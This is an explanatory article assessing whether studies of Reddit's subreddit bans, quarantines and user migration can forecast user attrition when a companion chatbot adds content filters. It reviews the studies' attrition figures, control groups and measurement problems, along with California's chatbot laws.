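# Do studies of community bans and quarantines predict whether users leave a filtered companion chatbot?

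## The question, and what bans, filters and retention mean

Content moderation means deciding what may appear on an online service and acting against what may not. On the discussion site Reddit, the most severe form is closing a whole community. Reddit began closing communities for harassment in 2015, and because posts are public, researchers could count how many members stopped taking part afterwards. Companion chatbots hold continuing social, romantic or role-play conversations with their users. The companies that run them now moderate them differently, by limiting what the chatbot may say, and some users may leave as a result.

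Suppose a companion app with 10,000 users plans to block romantic and sexual replies, and its managers want to know how many users will have left a month later. They have no trial of their own, so a colleague cites studies of Reddit's community bans and quarantines. The colleague is making a transfer, which means using an effect measured in one setting to predict the effect in another.

### Three readings of the Reddit studies

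The reassuring forecast is that few people leave. In *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events*, Thomas, Riehm and colleagues (2021) followed active members of eight banned communities and found that most bans led roughly 4% to 10% of them to stop posting anywhere on Reddit. If the same rates applied to the app, it would lose between 400 and 1,000 of its 10,000 users.

The alarming forecast is that users who leave will go somewhere less moderated. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021) studied two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them: r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Both new sites had fewer active users than the old communities, but the Trump supporters' posts became more hostile. *Reddit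 quarantined* raises a similar worry, that Reddit's milder measures may push hateful material to places where nobody checks it. A manager who applies this work to a companion chatbot would expect the filter to send users to an unfiltered rival app.

These forecasts support opposite decisions, but the findings behind them are compatible. Thomas and colleagues counted people who stopped posting on Reddit and did not track them off the site. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose two communities whose leaders had backed a move, so their results cannot be used to estimate how likely members of an ordinary banned community are to move. After the same ban, few people might leave, and those few might end up somewhere with looser rules. The app would then lose little business, but the people who left might be less safe.

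A third position is that the studies have no bearing on chatbots. Members of a banned community lose a meeting place and, to some extent, one another, while users of a filtered chatbot lose only some of the replies and keep their account, character and conversation. Reddit also closed many of these communities for hate or harassment, so their members are an unusual sample for predicting how other people will behave. This is a good objection to applying the studies' percentages to chatbots. It is a weaker objection to applying a cause of leaving, such as easy access to a close substitute, because that cause could operate in both settings.

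### What Reddit can take away

Reddit consists of subreddits, communities that users create around a topic. *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018) describes how they work. Registered users submit posts, such as links or text, which others vote up or down and comment on in branching threads. A post's votes and age determine how high it ranks on the subreddit's page and on the front page of each user who follows that subreddit. According to the paper, people follow subreddits rather than other people, unlike on Facebook or Twitter. Someone who loses a subreddit therefore loses a particular group of people and its habits, but can still use every other subreddit with the same account.

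When Reddit bans a subreddit, it makes the whole community inaccessible and removes all its earlier posts. Members usually keep their accounts, and they often try to set up a replacement, which Reddit typically shuts down quickly.

A quarantine keeps the community open but makes it harder to find. The subreddit disappears from search results and Reddit's front page, can no longer earn revenue, and shows visitors a warning about offensive content before they enter. *Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) presents quarantining as a softer alternative to a ban. Existing members can carry on much as before once they pass the warning, so a quarantine affects people who have not yet joined more than those who have.

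Real cases often mix these measures. Reddit quarantined r/Incels in late October 2017 and banned it two weeks later. It quarantined r/The_Donald in June 2019, stopped most members from posting in February 2020, and banned the subreddit in June 2020. By then the subreddit had been inactive for months, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues date the migration from the February restriction. Anyone applying a "ban effect" elsewhere needs to know which of these events it was measured from.

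Deplatforming is the removal of a person, group or service from a platform or from its hosting, as when Facebook and Twitter removed Donald Trump in 2021. Usage varies, and *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) also applies the word to community bans, including Reddit's closure of about 2,000 subreddits in June 2020. The difference matters for forecasting whether users leave, because members of a banned subreddit can stay on the platform, unlike people whose accounts have been removed.

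### Companion chatbots and their filters

A companion chatbot is one designed or used for ongoing social, romantic or role-play conversation. A California Legislature analysis gives Replika and Character.AI as examples of chatbots marketed for this purpose, unlike general-use models such as ChatGPT. On Character.AI alone, people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors and personas they have created, according to *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

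People use "safety filter" for several different things. In the strict sense, it means an output filter, a separate check that examines the model's reply before the user sees it. The check may be a second model or a list of forbidden terms, and it passes, blocks or replaces the reply. The filter doesn't change the model itself, and a user may notice where the character breaks off.

Safety tuning acts earlier than a filter. It is further training that changes what the model tends to say, so there is no blocked reply for anyone to notice. It can also make a character more reserved in conversations the company didn't intend to change.

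A refusal message tells the user that the system will not continue. The tuned model may write it, or the output filter may insert the same words. An age restriction blocks access to a feature for users judged to be under a set age. It is the closest of these measures to a ban because a defined group loses a whole activity.

Outsiders have trouble telling the measures apart. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that platforms rarely disclose their safety policies, and they tried to infer how three chatbots respond to vulnerable users from about 47,000 turns of conversation. Over four weeks, one of the chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, increasingly set boundaries or referred users elsewhere when they voiced inner distress. A transcript of such a reply may not reveal whether training or a separate check produced it. These replies are also hard to recognise, and the language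 model that labelled the conversations caught only about three in ten of those that human coders had marked as a boundary, pushback or referral.

A user is exposed to a filter if it would change their own conversations, so the number of exposed users depends on what the filter blocks. Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users to describe their relationship with chatbots in their own words. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots about a year later, 3.6% described a romantic or intimate partner and 42.3% a supportive companion. Someone who writes "companion" may still have romantic exchanges, but these figures suggest that a filter on romance would reach far fewer users than a filter on emotional support.

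### Retention, attrition and migration

Retention is the share of a defined group of users who are still active after a stated time, such as 30 days. Attrition is the share who have stopped. Gross attrition counts everyone who stopped, and net attrition subtracts those who would have stopped anyway. Researchers estimate how many would have stopped anyway by using a matched control group of similar users who were not subject to the restriction.

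In a hypothetical example, the app filters replies for 1,000 users and leaves 1,000 similar users unfiltered. After 30 days, 700 of the filtered users and 760 of the unfiltered users are still active.

- Retention under the filter is 70%, and gross attrition is 30%.
- Attrition in the control group is 24%.
- Net attrition is 30% minus 24%, or 6 percentage points, which is 60 people.

A manager who quoted the gross figure would blame the filter for 300 departures, five times the number it caused. The choice of base for the percentage matters as much as the subtraction. If those 2,000 people are all of the app's exposed users, filtering them all would cause about 120 departures, or 1.2% of the app's 10,000 users. Every active member of a banned subreddit is exposed to the ban, so a Reddit percentage is most comparable to a percentage of exposed users. The colleague who predicted 400 to 1,000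 departures applied the Reddit percentage to all 10,000 users.

Migration means moving activity to another community, app or site, whether or not the user also stays on the first. Suppose 90 of the 300 filtered users who stopped now talk to a rival chatbot, and 50 of the 700 who stayed have also started using one. Then 140 people have migrated, more than twice the net loss, and the app's retention figure would not show the migration of the 50 who stayed. Some of the 140 would have tried a rival even without the filter, so measuring the filter's effect on migration also requires a control group.

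These distinctions are not always clear in published figures. Cima and colleagues report that 15.6% of the regular commenters they followed abandoned Reddit after the 2020 bans. This is a before-and-after measure, based on 2,577 previously active people who posted no comment in the following seven months. They did not subtract departures in a control group, so attributing all of these departures to the bans is an inference. Thomas and colleagues did use control groups, matching users on account age, number of posts and the score they had received from other people's votes. Their 4% to 10% still appears to be a gross share, which they tested against the controls without subtracting the controls' own departures.

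Companion apps also have high natural turnover. Of the 439 people who answered Zhang and colleagues' follow-up survey, after an average of 12 months, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using Character.AI for any reason. Another 743 people answered only the first survey. Across all 1,182 people, the share who stopped would be 9% if everyone who skipped the follow-up was still using the app, and 72% if none of them were.

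### Posts as a stand-in for use

Researchers using Reddit's public data cannot see who visits the site. Thomas and colleagues count users as inactive once they stop posting and commenting, but note that these users may still visit and vote. The data also omit people who only read. r/DarkNetMarkets, a forum about illegal online markets, had 175,760 subscribers when Reddit banned it. The study's attrition figure covers only the 5,295 (3%) who met its threshold of ten posts or comments in the previous year. Cima and colleagues similarly narrowed their group from 194,000 commenters to the 16,828 who had commented every month for four months.

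The resulting error can overstate or understate attrition. Someone who stops writing but keeps reading counts as having left, which overstates it. Cima and colleagues count someone who used to comment daily and returns once in seven months as having stayed, which understates it. A person who moves to a new account under another name also appears to have left. Deleted accounts make users harder to track, and Medvedev and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quarter of Reddit comments have no author's name because the account was deleted.

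A chatbot company can track its users more completely than Reddit researchers can. Its logs can record every session, and one-to-one chat has few silent readers because using the product mostly means writing to it. The company's retention figure and the researchers' figure are therefore different quantities, even when both are reported as a percentage of "active users".

### Why operators need an answer now

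The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. This requirement covers both adults and children. The act doesn't prescribe a technique, but the law firm ZwillGen thinks it may require real-time monitoring of both prompts and generated replies, which would be close to an output filter.

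A second act goes much further for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, and even OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most new duties start on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). From July, operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The law sets civil penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*).

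The app's managers will still have a choice, and it affects which users their forecast must cover. They can determine each user's age and filter replies for children only. They can shut children out, which is an age restriction. If they do not determine ages, they must apply the children's protections to everyone, and adults who came for romance become exposed users too. Unless a parent changes the setting, the same law also limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. An operator that introduces the filter and the time limits together in July 2027 will not be able to tell from a before-and-after count which of them drove users away.

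## How many users leave after a subreddit ban

Some members of a banned subreddit would have left anyway, so researchers, like an operator that changes two things at once, have trouble isolating the effect of the ban. Across studies, the share of members who stopped posting ranges from about 4% to 32%. The communities differed, and so did the researchers' choices about whom to follow, how long to wait and whether to subtract ordinary departures.

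### The 2015 bans

On 10 June 2015, Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, where members ridiculed photographs of overweight people. It banned r/CoonTown, a racist forum, at the start of August. *You Can’t Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) followed the 22,211 people who had posted at least five times in r/fatpeoplehate that year and the 3,347 who had done so in r/CoonTown.

To build a control group, they listed the 200 other subreddits most popular with the banned communities' members and collected people who had posted there but never in the banned community. They matched each member with the person closest in account age, total comment score and number of posts. They then counted the accounts that posted nothing after the ban, using data that ran to the end of 2015.

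- For r/fatpeoplehate, 21.2% of members stopped, against 10.5% of controls. Net attrition was 10.7 percentage points, or about 2,370 people.
- For r/CoonTown, 19.3% of members stopped, against 15.7% of controls. Net attrition was 3.6 points, or about 120 people.

The gross figures are almost the same, but the net figure for r/fatpeoplehate is about three times that for r/CoonTown. Chance does not explain the gap, because the 95% intervals implied by these counts (roughly 10 to 11.3 points for r/fatpeoplehate and 1.8 to 5.5 for r/CoonTown) do not overlap.

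On 2 July that summer, Reddit dismissed an employee on whom volunteer moderators relied, and 2,278 subreddits shut down in protest. Activity fell across the site. Comparing activity only before and after the bans would have wrongly attributed some of those departures to the bans. The control group helps correct for this because its users experienced the same protest.

The r/CoonTown estimate may still be too low. The researchers drew their controls from people who posted between January and June, but the ban came in August. A control user who left Reddit in July therefore counts as inactive after the ban, which makes ordinary turnover look higher than it was.

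Deleted accounts, which Chandrasekharan and colleagues list separately, further complicate the comparison. Among r/fatpeoplehate members, 12.0% had deleted their accounts, compared with 11.2% of controls. Among r/CoonTown members, 21.3% had, compared with 13.4% of controls. If no account appears in both the inactive and the deleted group, adding the two gives a net loss of about 11.5 percentage points for each community. Reddit may therefore have lost similar shares of the two communities, with r/CoonTown's members more likely to delete their accounts when they left. This is uncertain because the researchers could not date the deletions.

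Saleem and Ruths (2018), in *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community*, studied only the 13,916 people who commented in r/fatpeoplehate more than in any other subreddit, and compared them with an equal number of users from across Reddit. In the two months after the ban, almost 1.75 times as many r/fatpeoplehate users as comparison users stopped commenting. They don't report the percentages behind this ratio, so readers can't calculate how many users left.

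The study's comparison group also has two faults that bias its departure rate in opposite directions. It includes people who first commented after the ban, which lowers the rate because they had less time to stop. But its members also commented less than the r/fatpeoplehate users, about 42 times each over the four months compared with 63, and light users generally leave more often. The study supports the finding that the ban drove people away, but it is weak evidence of how many.

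### Eight bans and two control groups

Thomas and colleagues extended the method to eight bans between June 2015 and September 2018, and matched each active member with two control users. The first came from other subreddits that the members used, and shared the member's interests but might also belong to other hateful communities. The second came from r/AskReddit, a very large general forum, and was less likely to belong to such communities.

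A member might complain about the ban in other subreddits for two weeks before going silent. To include such people, the researchers repeated the count with grace periods of one, two, three and four weeks, ignoring anything posted in that time. Most bans still led significantly more members than controls to stop posting, but the share who stopped was almost always below 10%.

That result is hard to reconcile with the 21.2% that Chandrasekharan and colleagues found, because both studies include r/fatpeoplehate. Thomas and colleagues say they had expected a larger effect. Their threshold of ten posts or comments, instead of five, probably explains part of the difference, since it excluded casual accounts and left 16,548 r/fatpeoplehate members instead of 22,211. If their figure of just below 10% were net, it would nearly match the earlier study's 10.7 points, but it appears to be gross, so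 the disagreement remains unresolved.

Reddit's ban of r/GunsForSale in March 2018 caused no significant attrition among its 1,040 active members compared with their controls. Thomas and colleagues suggest that they stayed because Reddit still had other gun communities, including r/GunAccessoriesForSale, created on the day of the ban. With a group this small, the test could easily have missed a net loss of one or two percentage points. But the members' posting supports the explanation, since it did not fall relative to the controls. Members of the other seven communities each made between one and eight fewer posts and comments a week than expected from the first control group.

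Even a matched control group may not rule out other causes of a change in posting. Members of r/DarkNetMarkets used Bitcoin for payment, and its price crashed in December 2017, three months before Reddit banned the forum. The crash had already changed how much members posted. The matched controls would not have had the same stake in Bitcoin, so the comparison may attribute some of the crash's effect to the ban.

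Most members of most banned communities kept posting much as before. The researchers tested each person's history for an abrupt change in how much they posted or in which subreddits. Such changes were most common in r/greatawakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, where 10.2% of members showed one. In most communities the figure was below 5%.

### The Great Ban of 2020

The 15.6% that Cima and colleagues reported after the June 2020 bans, known as the Great Ban, is an average across 15 of the largest communities. The rate varied widely between communities, as their counts for the five with the most core users (regular commenters) show. The last column also counts people who had never commented outside the banned communities.

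| Community | Core users who also commented elsewhere | Stopped | Share | Share including people with no comments elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChapoTrapHouse | 9,205 | 886 | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| r/The_Donald | 4,132 | 987 | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| r/ConsumeProduct | 1,719 | 444 | 25.8% | 26.3% |
| r/DarkHumorAndMemes | 1,617 | 225 | 13.9% | 14.7% |
| r/GenderCritical | 1,039 | 333 | 32.0% | 35.3% |
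| All 15 communities | 16,540 | 2,577 | 15.6% | 17.0% |

r/ChapoTrapHouse, a left-wing forum named after a podcast, supplied more than half of the core users and pulls the average down. Among the 7,335 who were not core users there, 23.1% stopped. Someone who knew only that figure and used it to forecast r/ChapoTrapHouse would have predicted more than twice the actual loss, even though the platform, the date and the method of counting were all the same.

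The last column matters because the researchers excluded 288 of the study's 16,828 core users. They measured the ban's effect by comparing users' comments elsewhere on Reddit before and after it, and these 288 had commented nowhere else. They had the least reason to stay, and none of them appear in the comments collected from after the ban, so they apparently all stopped commenting. Counting them raises attrition to 2,865 of 16,828, or 17.0%. The correction is small overall but larger for r/GenderCritical, a forum opposed to transgender rights, where about one core user in twenty had commented nowhere else.

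The count is also too high because it includes any core user who quit Reddit in April or May, before the ban on 29 June. To qualify as a core user, someone only had to comment every month from December to March. The problem is worst for r/The_Donald, whose members had been unable to post freely since February.

### Subtracting ordinary departures

Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, added the comparison group that the first study of the Great Ban lacked. The group was 16,937 people who commented in r/AskReddit, r/worldnews or r/politics and never in the 15 banned communities. Over the same period, 304 of them (1.8%) stopped commenting. Subtracting that rate from the rate for the banned communities' users leaves net attrition of 13.8 percentage points, or about 2,280 of the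 2,577 departures.

The researchers used difference-in-differences, the method named in the title, to study the toxicity of people who stayed. This method compares the change in one group with the change in another. For departures, they report only the two percentages, and they did not match the groups person by person. In the seven months before the ban, the comparison users averaged about 1,090 comments each, while core users of the banned communities averaged about 500 outside those communities. Heavy users leave less often, so 1.8% probably underestimates ordinary turnover among the banned communities' members.

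*Beyond Trial-and-Error* (Tessa, Cima and colleagues, 2024) divides the same core users into fifths by number of comments before the ban. In the most active fifth, people with more than 731 comments, 10.9% left. That is still six times the comparison group's rate, and about 9 points higher, so different levels of activity cannot explain the whole effect.

In the same paper, the share of users who left depends on how leaving is defined. After removing 297 outliers, mostly people with very little activity, Tessa and colleagues found that 14.9% of core users posted nothing in the seven months after the ban. The share rises to 26.9% when it also includes users who posted in the first four months but not in the last three. An app's retention figure resembles this second measure. Nobody has published the matching figure for a comparison group, so nobody knows how much of the 26.9% the ban caused.

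The newest study, *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026), seems to contradict all of this. It reports that the 2020 ban did not lead members to leave Reddit. Di Lizia and Shevchenko followed about 189,000 people who had commented at least once in any of 112 banned communities between January and March 2020. They compared the week of each person's last comment that year with the same measure for all other Reddit users who had commented in those months. They found no observable difference in the rates at which the two groups stopped commenting.

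Both results can be true. If the ban caused 2,280 core users to leave and no one else, that would be 1.2% of the 189,000 people, which would be hard to see in a chart of weekly departures. Most of the 189,000 were not regulars, and someone who commented once in a forum loses little when it closes. The finding for all 189,000 is good evidence against a mass exit but weak evidence about whether committed members left.

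Di Lizia and Shevchenko also measured how much people wrote outside the banned communities. They defined their own core group as the quarter of members who had made the largest share of their comments in banned communities, provided they had commented at least 50 times on Reddit. After the ban, this group wrote about 5% more elsewhere according to the paper's results, though its introduction gives 10%. The estimate omits weeks in which a person wrote nothing, so it describes only people who were still posting.

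The increase came from left-leaning members, who wrote about 15% more, while right-leaning members showed no change. The economists suggest that left-wing members could find substitutes more easily. That would fit the low attrition at r/ChapoTrapHouse, by far the largest left-wing community in the ban, and it resembles the explanation for r/GunsForSale. Nobody measured how close the substitutes were in either case.

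### Why the percentages differ

| Study | Members followed | Counted as having left | Members who left | Comparison users who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekharan and colleagues, r/fatpeoplehate | 5 or more posts | No posts for the rest of 2015 | 21.2% | 10.5% |
| Chandrasekharan and colleagues, r/CoonTown | 5 or more posts | No posts for the rest of 2015 | 19.3% | 15.7% |
| Thomas and colleagues, eight bans | 10 or more posts in a year | Silent after a grace period of 1 to 4 weeks | About 4% to 10% | Varies by ban |
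| Cima and colleagues, Great Ban | A comment every month for four months | No comments for seven months | 15.6% | 1.8% |
| Tessa and colleagues, Great Ban | The same, without outliers | No comments in months five to seven | 26.9% | Not measured |
| Di Lizia and Shevchenko, Great Ban | 1 or more comments in three months | Week of last comment in 2020 | No observable difference | No observable difference |

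The 15.6% and "4% to 10%" figures measure attrition in different groups of users, so averaging them would be misleading. One sample required only ten posts in a year, while the other required a comment in the same community every month for four months, which selects regulars. Thomas and colleagues found that people who contributed more to a banned community were more likely to leave, so a sample of regulars should show higher attrition.

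The two teams also tracked different activity for different lengths of time. Cima and colleagues collected only comments, so someone who kept submitting links without commenting would appear to have left. They stopped collecting after seven months. Thomas and colleagues collected both posts and comments for a year after each ban, so someone who returned in the ninth month could count as having stayed. Both differences raise the 2020 figure.

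The bans also differed. In 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 communities under one new policy, so a member of one may have lost several related forums at once and had fewer places left to go on Reddit.

Only three comparisons give a net figure: 3.6 percentage points for r/CoonTown, 10.7 for r/fatpeoplehate, and about 9 to 14 for the Great Ban's core users. Of the figures in this group, only these can be compared with a forecast of net attrition among exposed users. For an app with 2,000 exposed users, they would imply roughly 70 to 280 departures, compared with the colleague's 400 to 1,000. This calculation puts the figures in the same units, but a filter is still not equivalent to a ban.

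### Who leaves

Thomas and colleagues found that people who wrote a lot in the banned community were more likely to leave. Heavy use of Reddit as a whole was linked to staying. After the Great Ban, 11% of the most active fifth of core users left, compared with about 24% of the least active fifth, who had 55 comments or fewer. Both patterns fit the explanation that people leave when the banned community was most of what they used Reddit for. Tessa and colleagues found direct support for this, as the balance between banned and other subreddits in a person's history was among the best predictors of whether they left.

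Users who left after the bans had written more toxic comments than those who stayed, but toxic users seem to leave Reddit more often in general. Cima and colleagues scored every comment with Detoxify, software that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1, and found that leavers had been more toxic than stayers in 14 of the 15 communities. In the later study, leavers averaged 0.167 and stayers 0.147 among the banned communities' core users. Among comparison users, whom the ban did not affect, leavers averaged 0.145 and stayers 0.120. The gap was at least as wide without a ban, which casts doubt on whether bans selectively remove the most hostile members.

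### Predicting who will leave

Tessa and colleagues tried to predict which users would leave. They trained several kinds of statistical model on 142 measures of each user's activity, toxicity, writing style and relations with other users before the ban. A common score for such models is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen leaver above a randomly chosen stayer. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

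Their best model reached 0.930. It classified 91.4% of people correctly, but guessing that everyone stays would have been right about 85% of the time. The model identified 74% of the people who left, and 66% of those it flagged as likely to leave did so.

The strongest single predictor of leaving was the trend in a person's comments outside the banned communities. People whose activity was already falling were more likely to leave, which suggests that some of them would have left regardless of the ban. This predictor may also make the model look more accurate than it is, because anyone who stopped commenting in April or May has a steeply falling trend and also counts as a leaver in July. Some of the model's correct predictions may therefore be for people who had already left.

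Thomas and colleagues got lower scores with simpler data, using only the number of posts and comments a person had made in each subreddit over the previous six months. Their model's AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.81 across the eight bans. It did about as well, 0.63 to 0.79, after events that closed no subreddit, such as a football team's move to another city or the release of a *Star Wars* film. The model therefore probably identifies people who tend to leave Reddit, whether or not there is a ban. A manager could use such a model to find users at risk of leaving, but not to tell which of them would leave because of a filter.

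Forecasting departures from a newly banned community is harder still. Tessa and colleagues trained their model on 14 of the 15 banned communities and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each community. The average AUC fell from 0.930 to 0.784. They regard this loss as moderate, but the drop was severe for the definition of leaving closest to an app's retention figure, silence in the last three months. For that definition, the AUC fell from 0.816 with all communities in the training data to an average of about 0.58 for unseen communities, little better than chance.

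The model's errors also don't cancel out in a forecast of the total number of leavers. For r/The_Donald, it flagged about a third fewer people than actually left. For r/ChapoTrapHouse, judging from its published scores, it flagged roughly 70% of members as leavers, when about 9% left.

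## Where users go after bans and deplatforming

People who leave Reddit may drop a topic or continue with it elsewhere, and Reddit's own data cannot show which. Similarly, a companion app's data cannot show whether a user who quits after a filter is added has lost interest in role-play or resumed it on an unfiltered competitor.

### How researchers follow people across sites

Competing platforms do not publish lists of shared users, so researchers have to infer who moved, most commonly by looking for the same username on both sites. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched 8,651 people between r/The_Donald and its successor, thedonald.win, about a fifth of the new site's users. Between r/Incels and incels.co they matched 286 people, or about 13%. This method misses anyone who chose a new name, and it over-represents heavy users. In the four months before the move, the matched r/The_Donald users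 had posted 127 times each, compared with 37 for the average member.

Username matching can also link accounts that belong to different people. To reduce this risk, Newell, Jurgens and colleagues, in *User Migration in Online Social Networks* (2016), linked only accounts with unusual names, not ones like "joe". Their blind check could establish only that at least 60% of the links were correct.

Researchers can instead count new accounts at the destination. In *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) did this for Voat, an almost unmoderated near-copy of Reddit that closed in December 2020. They took the number of people joining a Voat community each day, subtracted the average from before the Reddit ban, and treated the excess over six months as arrivals from Reddit. This count includes people who changed their usernames, but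 also anyone the publicity attracted from elsewhere.

A third source of evidence is what people on the destination site write about moving. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, searched Voat for such messages and checked the search against 609 hand-labelled messages. The strictest search found only 13% of the messages about moving between sites, and only about 20% of the messages it flagged were on that topic.

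Even a search that found every message about moving would not measure how many users moved. Voat's counterpart to r/fatpeoplehate had 180 posts and comments in the 90 days before Reddit banned the subreddit, and 46,750 in the 90 days from the ban. By Ahmed's hand-labelled estimates, the share of messages about moving fell from 3.8% to 0.6%, while their number rose from roughly 7 to 260. Someone who tracked only the percentage would have concluded that interest in moving had collapsed, even though users were arriving in large numbers.

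Tracking software on people's devices avoids most of these problems because it records visits to many sites and includes people who read but don't post. Its weakness is that few members of a general panel use any particular fringe site.

### Two communities with their own websites

The moves from r/The_Donald and r/Incels to new sites are the best-documented cases. In the 120 days before Reddit restricted r/The_Donald, 80,002 people posted there; in the 120 days after, 38,510 posted on the new site. For r/Incels, the number fell from 18,088 to 2,270.

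Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also fitted trend lines to the daily figures before and after the move and measured the gap between the lines. The Trump supporters' community lost about 4,800 daily active users, or 65% of its earlier average. Its daily posts fell by 55%, and it attracted about 30% fewer newcomers. Daily posts in the incel community fell by 73%.

Daily posts per active user rose by 31% among the Trump supporters and by 123% among the incels. This does not show that Reddit's action energised them, because the people who moved had been heavy posters all along. Casual members had dropped out, so users of thedonald.win averaged 73 posts in four months, about twice the old subreddit's average of 37. That was still well below the 127 that the matched members had averaged on Reddit.

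Individual histories support this explanation, which researchers call self-selection. The typical matched Trump supporter posted about 43% less after the move, and the typical matched incel about 31% less. The change depended heavily on how active a person had been before:

| Activity on Reddit before the move | Trump supporters' posts afterwards | Incels' posts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 2.1 times as many | 3.7 times as many |
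| Second quarter | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |
| Third quarter | 0.4 times | 0.4 times |
| Most active quarter | 0.25 times | 0.27 times |

The increase in the least active quarter comes partly from the method. These Trump supporters had posted between one and six times on Reddit, and a matched user must have posted at least once on each site, so someone with a single earlier post could not show a decrease. Some of the drop among the heaviest posters would have happened without a move, since people selected for an unusually busy period tend to post less in the next one. Still, a fall to a quarter of the previous level is strong evidence that the move did not lead the most committed members to post more.

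### From Reddit to Voat

Most people who try an alternative do not adopt it. In the summer of 2015, after the r/fatpeoplehate ban and the moderators' protest, many Reddit users announced that they were leaving. Newell and colleagues linked 18,296 accounts on four alternative sites to Reddit accounts and sorted their owners by what they did between June and August:

- 56% were "tourists", who posted on the alternative in a single burst and did not return.
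- 35% were "dual citizens", who kept posting there for more than a week but did not consistently post more there than on Reddit.
- 9% were "migrants", who posted more on the alternative than on Reddit for at least two weeks.

Total activity on Reddit hardly changed. To find out why people stayed or left, the researchers analysed 2,987 comments and 267 survey responses. Complaints about how Reddit was run were the biggest reason to leave, and Voat's tolerance of offensive speech was a strong attraction. People returned to Reddit mainly for its unique content. The alternative sites had enough users to cover popular subjects but too few to sustain forums on narrow ones.

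Migrants to Voat posted 82% more there than they had on Reddit, which seems to conflict with the drop in posting among the Trump supporters. At least part of the difference arises because people counted as migrants only if they became more active on the new site than they had been on the old one.

Monti and colleagues compared the ban of r/fatpeoplehate in 2015 with that of r/greatawakening, the QAnon forum, in 2018. Their published counts divide the members as follows:

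| What members did in the six months after the ban | r/fatpeoplehate | r/greatawakening |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit and did not join Voat | 65% | 29% |
| Stayed on Reddit and joined Voat | 15% | 29% |
| Left Reddit and joined Voat | 4% | 20% |
| Left Reddit and did not join Voat | 16% | 22% |

The two middle rows are the least certain. The researchers knew how many people had joined Voat, but they could check whether someone was still on Reddit only if that person had kept the same username. They assumed that everyone else behaved like the 2,596 and 1,315 people who had kept theirs.

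The share of r/greatawakening members who left Reddit, 42%, is also far higher than the rates Thomas and colleagues found for the same ban. Monti and colleagues included anyone who had posted even once in six months and did not subtract ordinary departures. Casual participants come and go even without a ban. *Users volatility on Reddit and Voat* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) found that most people who comment in a community soon stop. Monti and colleagues counted both communities the same way, so the contrast between them is more reliable than either set of percentages.

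The QAnon followers also rebuilt more of their old relationships. Monti and colleagues treated two people as connected if they had commented on the same post, then checked how many of the Reddit connections reappeared on Voat. The figure was 16.7% for r/greatawakening, well above what random commenting would produce, and 9.4% for r/fatpeoplehate, which was no higher than chance.

QAnon may have given its followers an identity and a shared body of claims to study, while members of r/fatpeoplehate may have treated it as a casual pastime. A small group of enthusiasts also did much of the rebuilding on Voat. Among the QAnon followers who joined Voat, those who had left Reddit completely wrote 11.3 messages a month there, compared with 7.0 for those who used both sites. The difference was smaller for r/fatpeoplehate, at 8.3 compared with 7.3.

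Ahmed's counts suggest another possible explanation. Voat's QAnon community already had 3,727 posts and comments in the 90 days before the Reddit ban, about twenty times as many as the r/fatpeoplehate counterpart had before that subreddit was banned. The QAnon followers joined an active forum on a site that also had active communities for Trump supporters and conspiracy theorists. With only two bans, three years apart, the studies cannot separate the effect of members' commitment from the effect of having an established place to go.

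### A move in the opposite direction

Some members of a banned community go to one that opposes it. In *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025) studied r/exredpill, a subreddit for people trying to leave the "manosphere", a loose group of anti-feminist movements. Reddit banned two manosphere communities, r/Braincels in 2019 and r/MGTOW (Men Going Their Own Way) in 2021. The researchers used 48 other subreddits with similar audiences to estimate how busy r/exredpill would have been without each ban.

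Activity in r/exredpill was 88% higher than expected after the r/Braincels ban and 65% higher after the r/MGTOW ban. The number of people arriving from the banned communities rose by 95% after the first ban and 23% after the second. Quarantines of the same communities had no reliable effect. A hand check of 200 comments found no attacks or manosphere advocacy in 94% of them, so the new arrivals were not mainly there to cause trouble.

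These percentages describe very small numbers of people. The bans brought an estimated 46 extra people from r/Braincels and 21 from r/MGTOW to r/exredpill, while the dataset contains 50,379 r/Braincels users. The true number is probably higher, because the count omits people who only read r/exredpill or joined under a new name. The estimates are good evidence that a ban can prompt a few people to reconsider, but they don't show that most do.

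### Removing people and services

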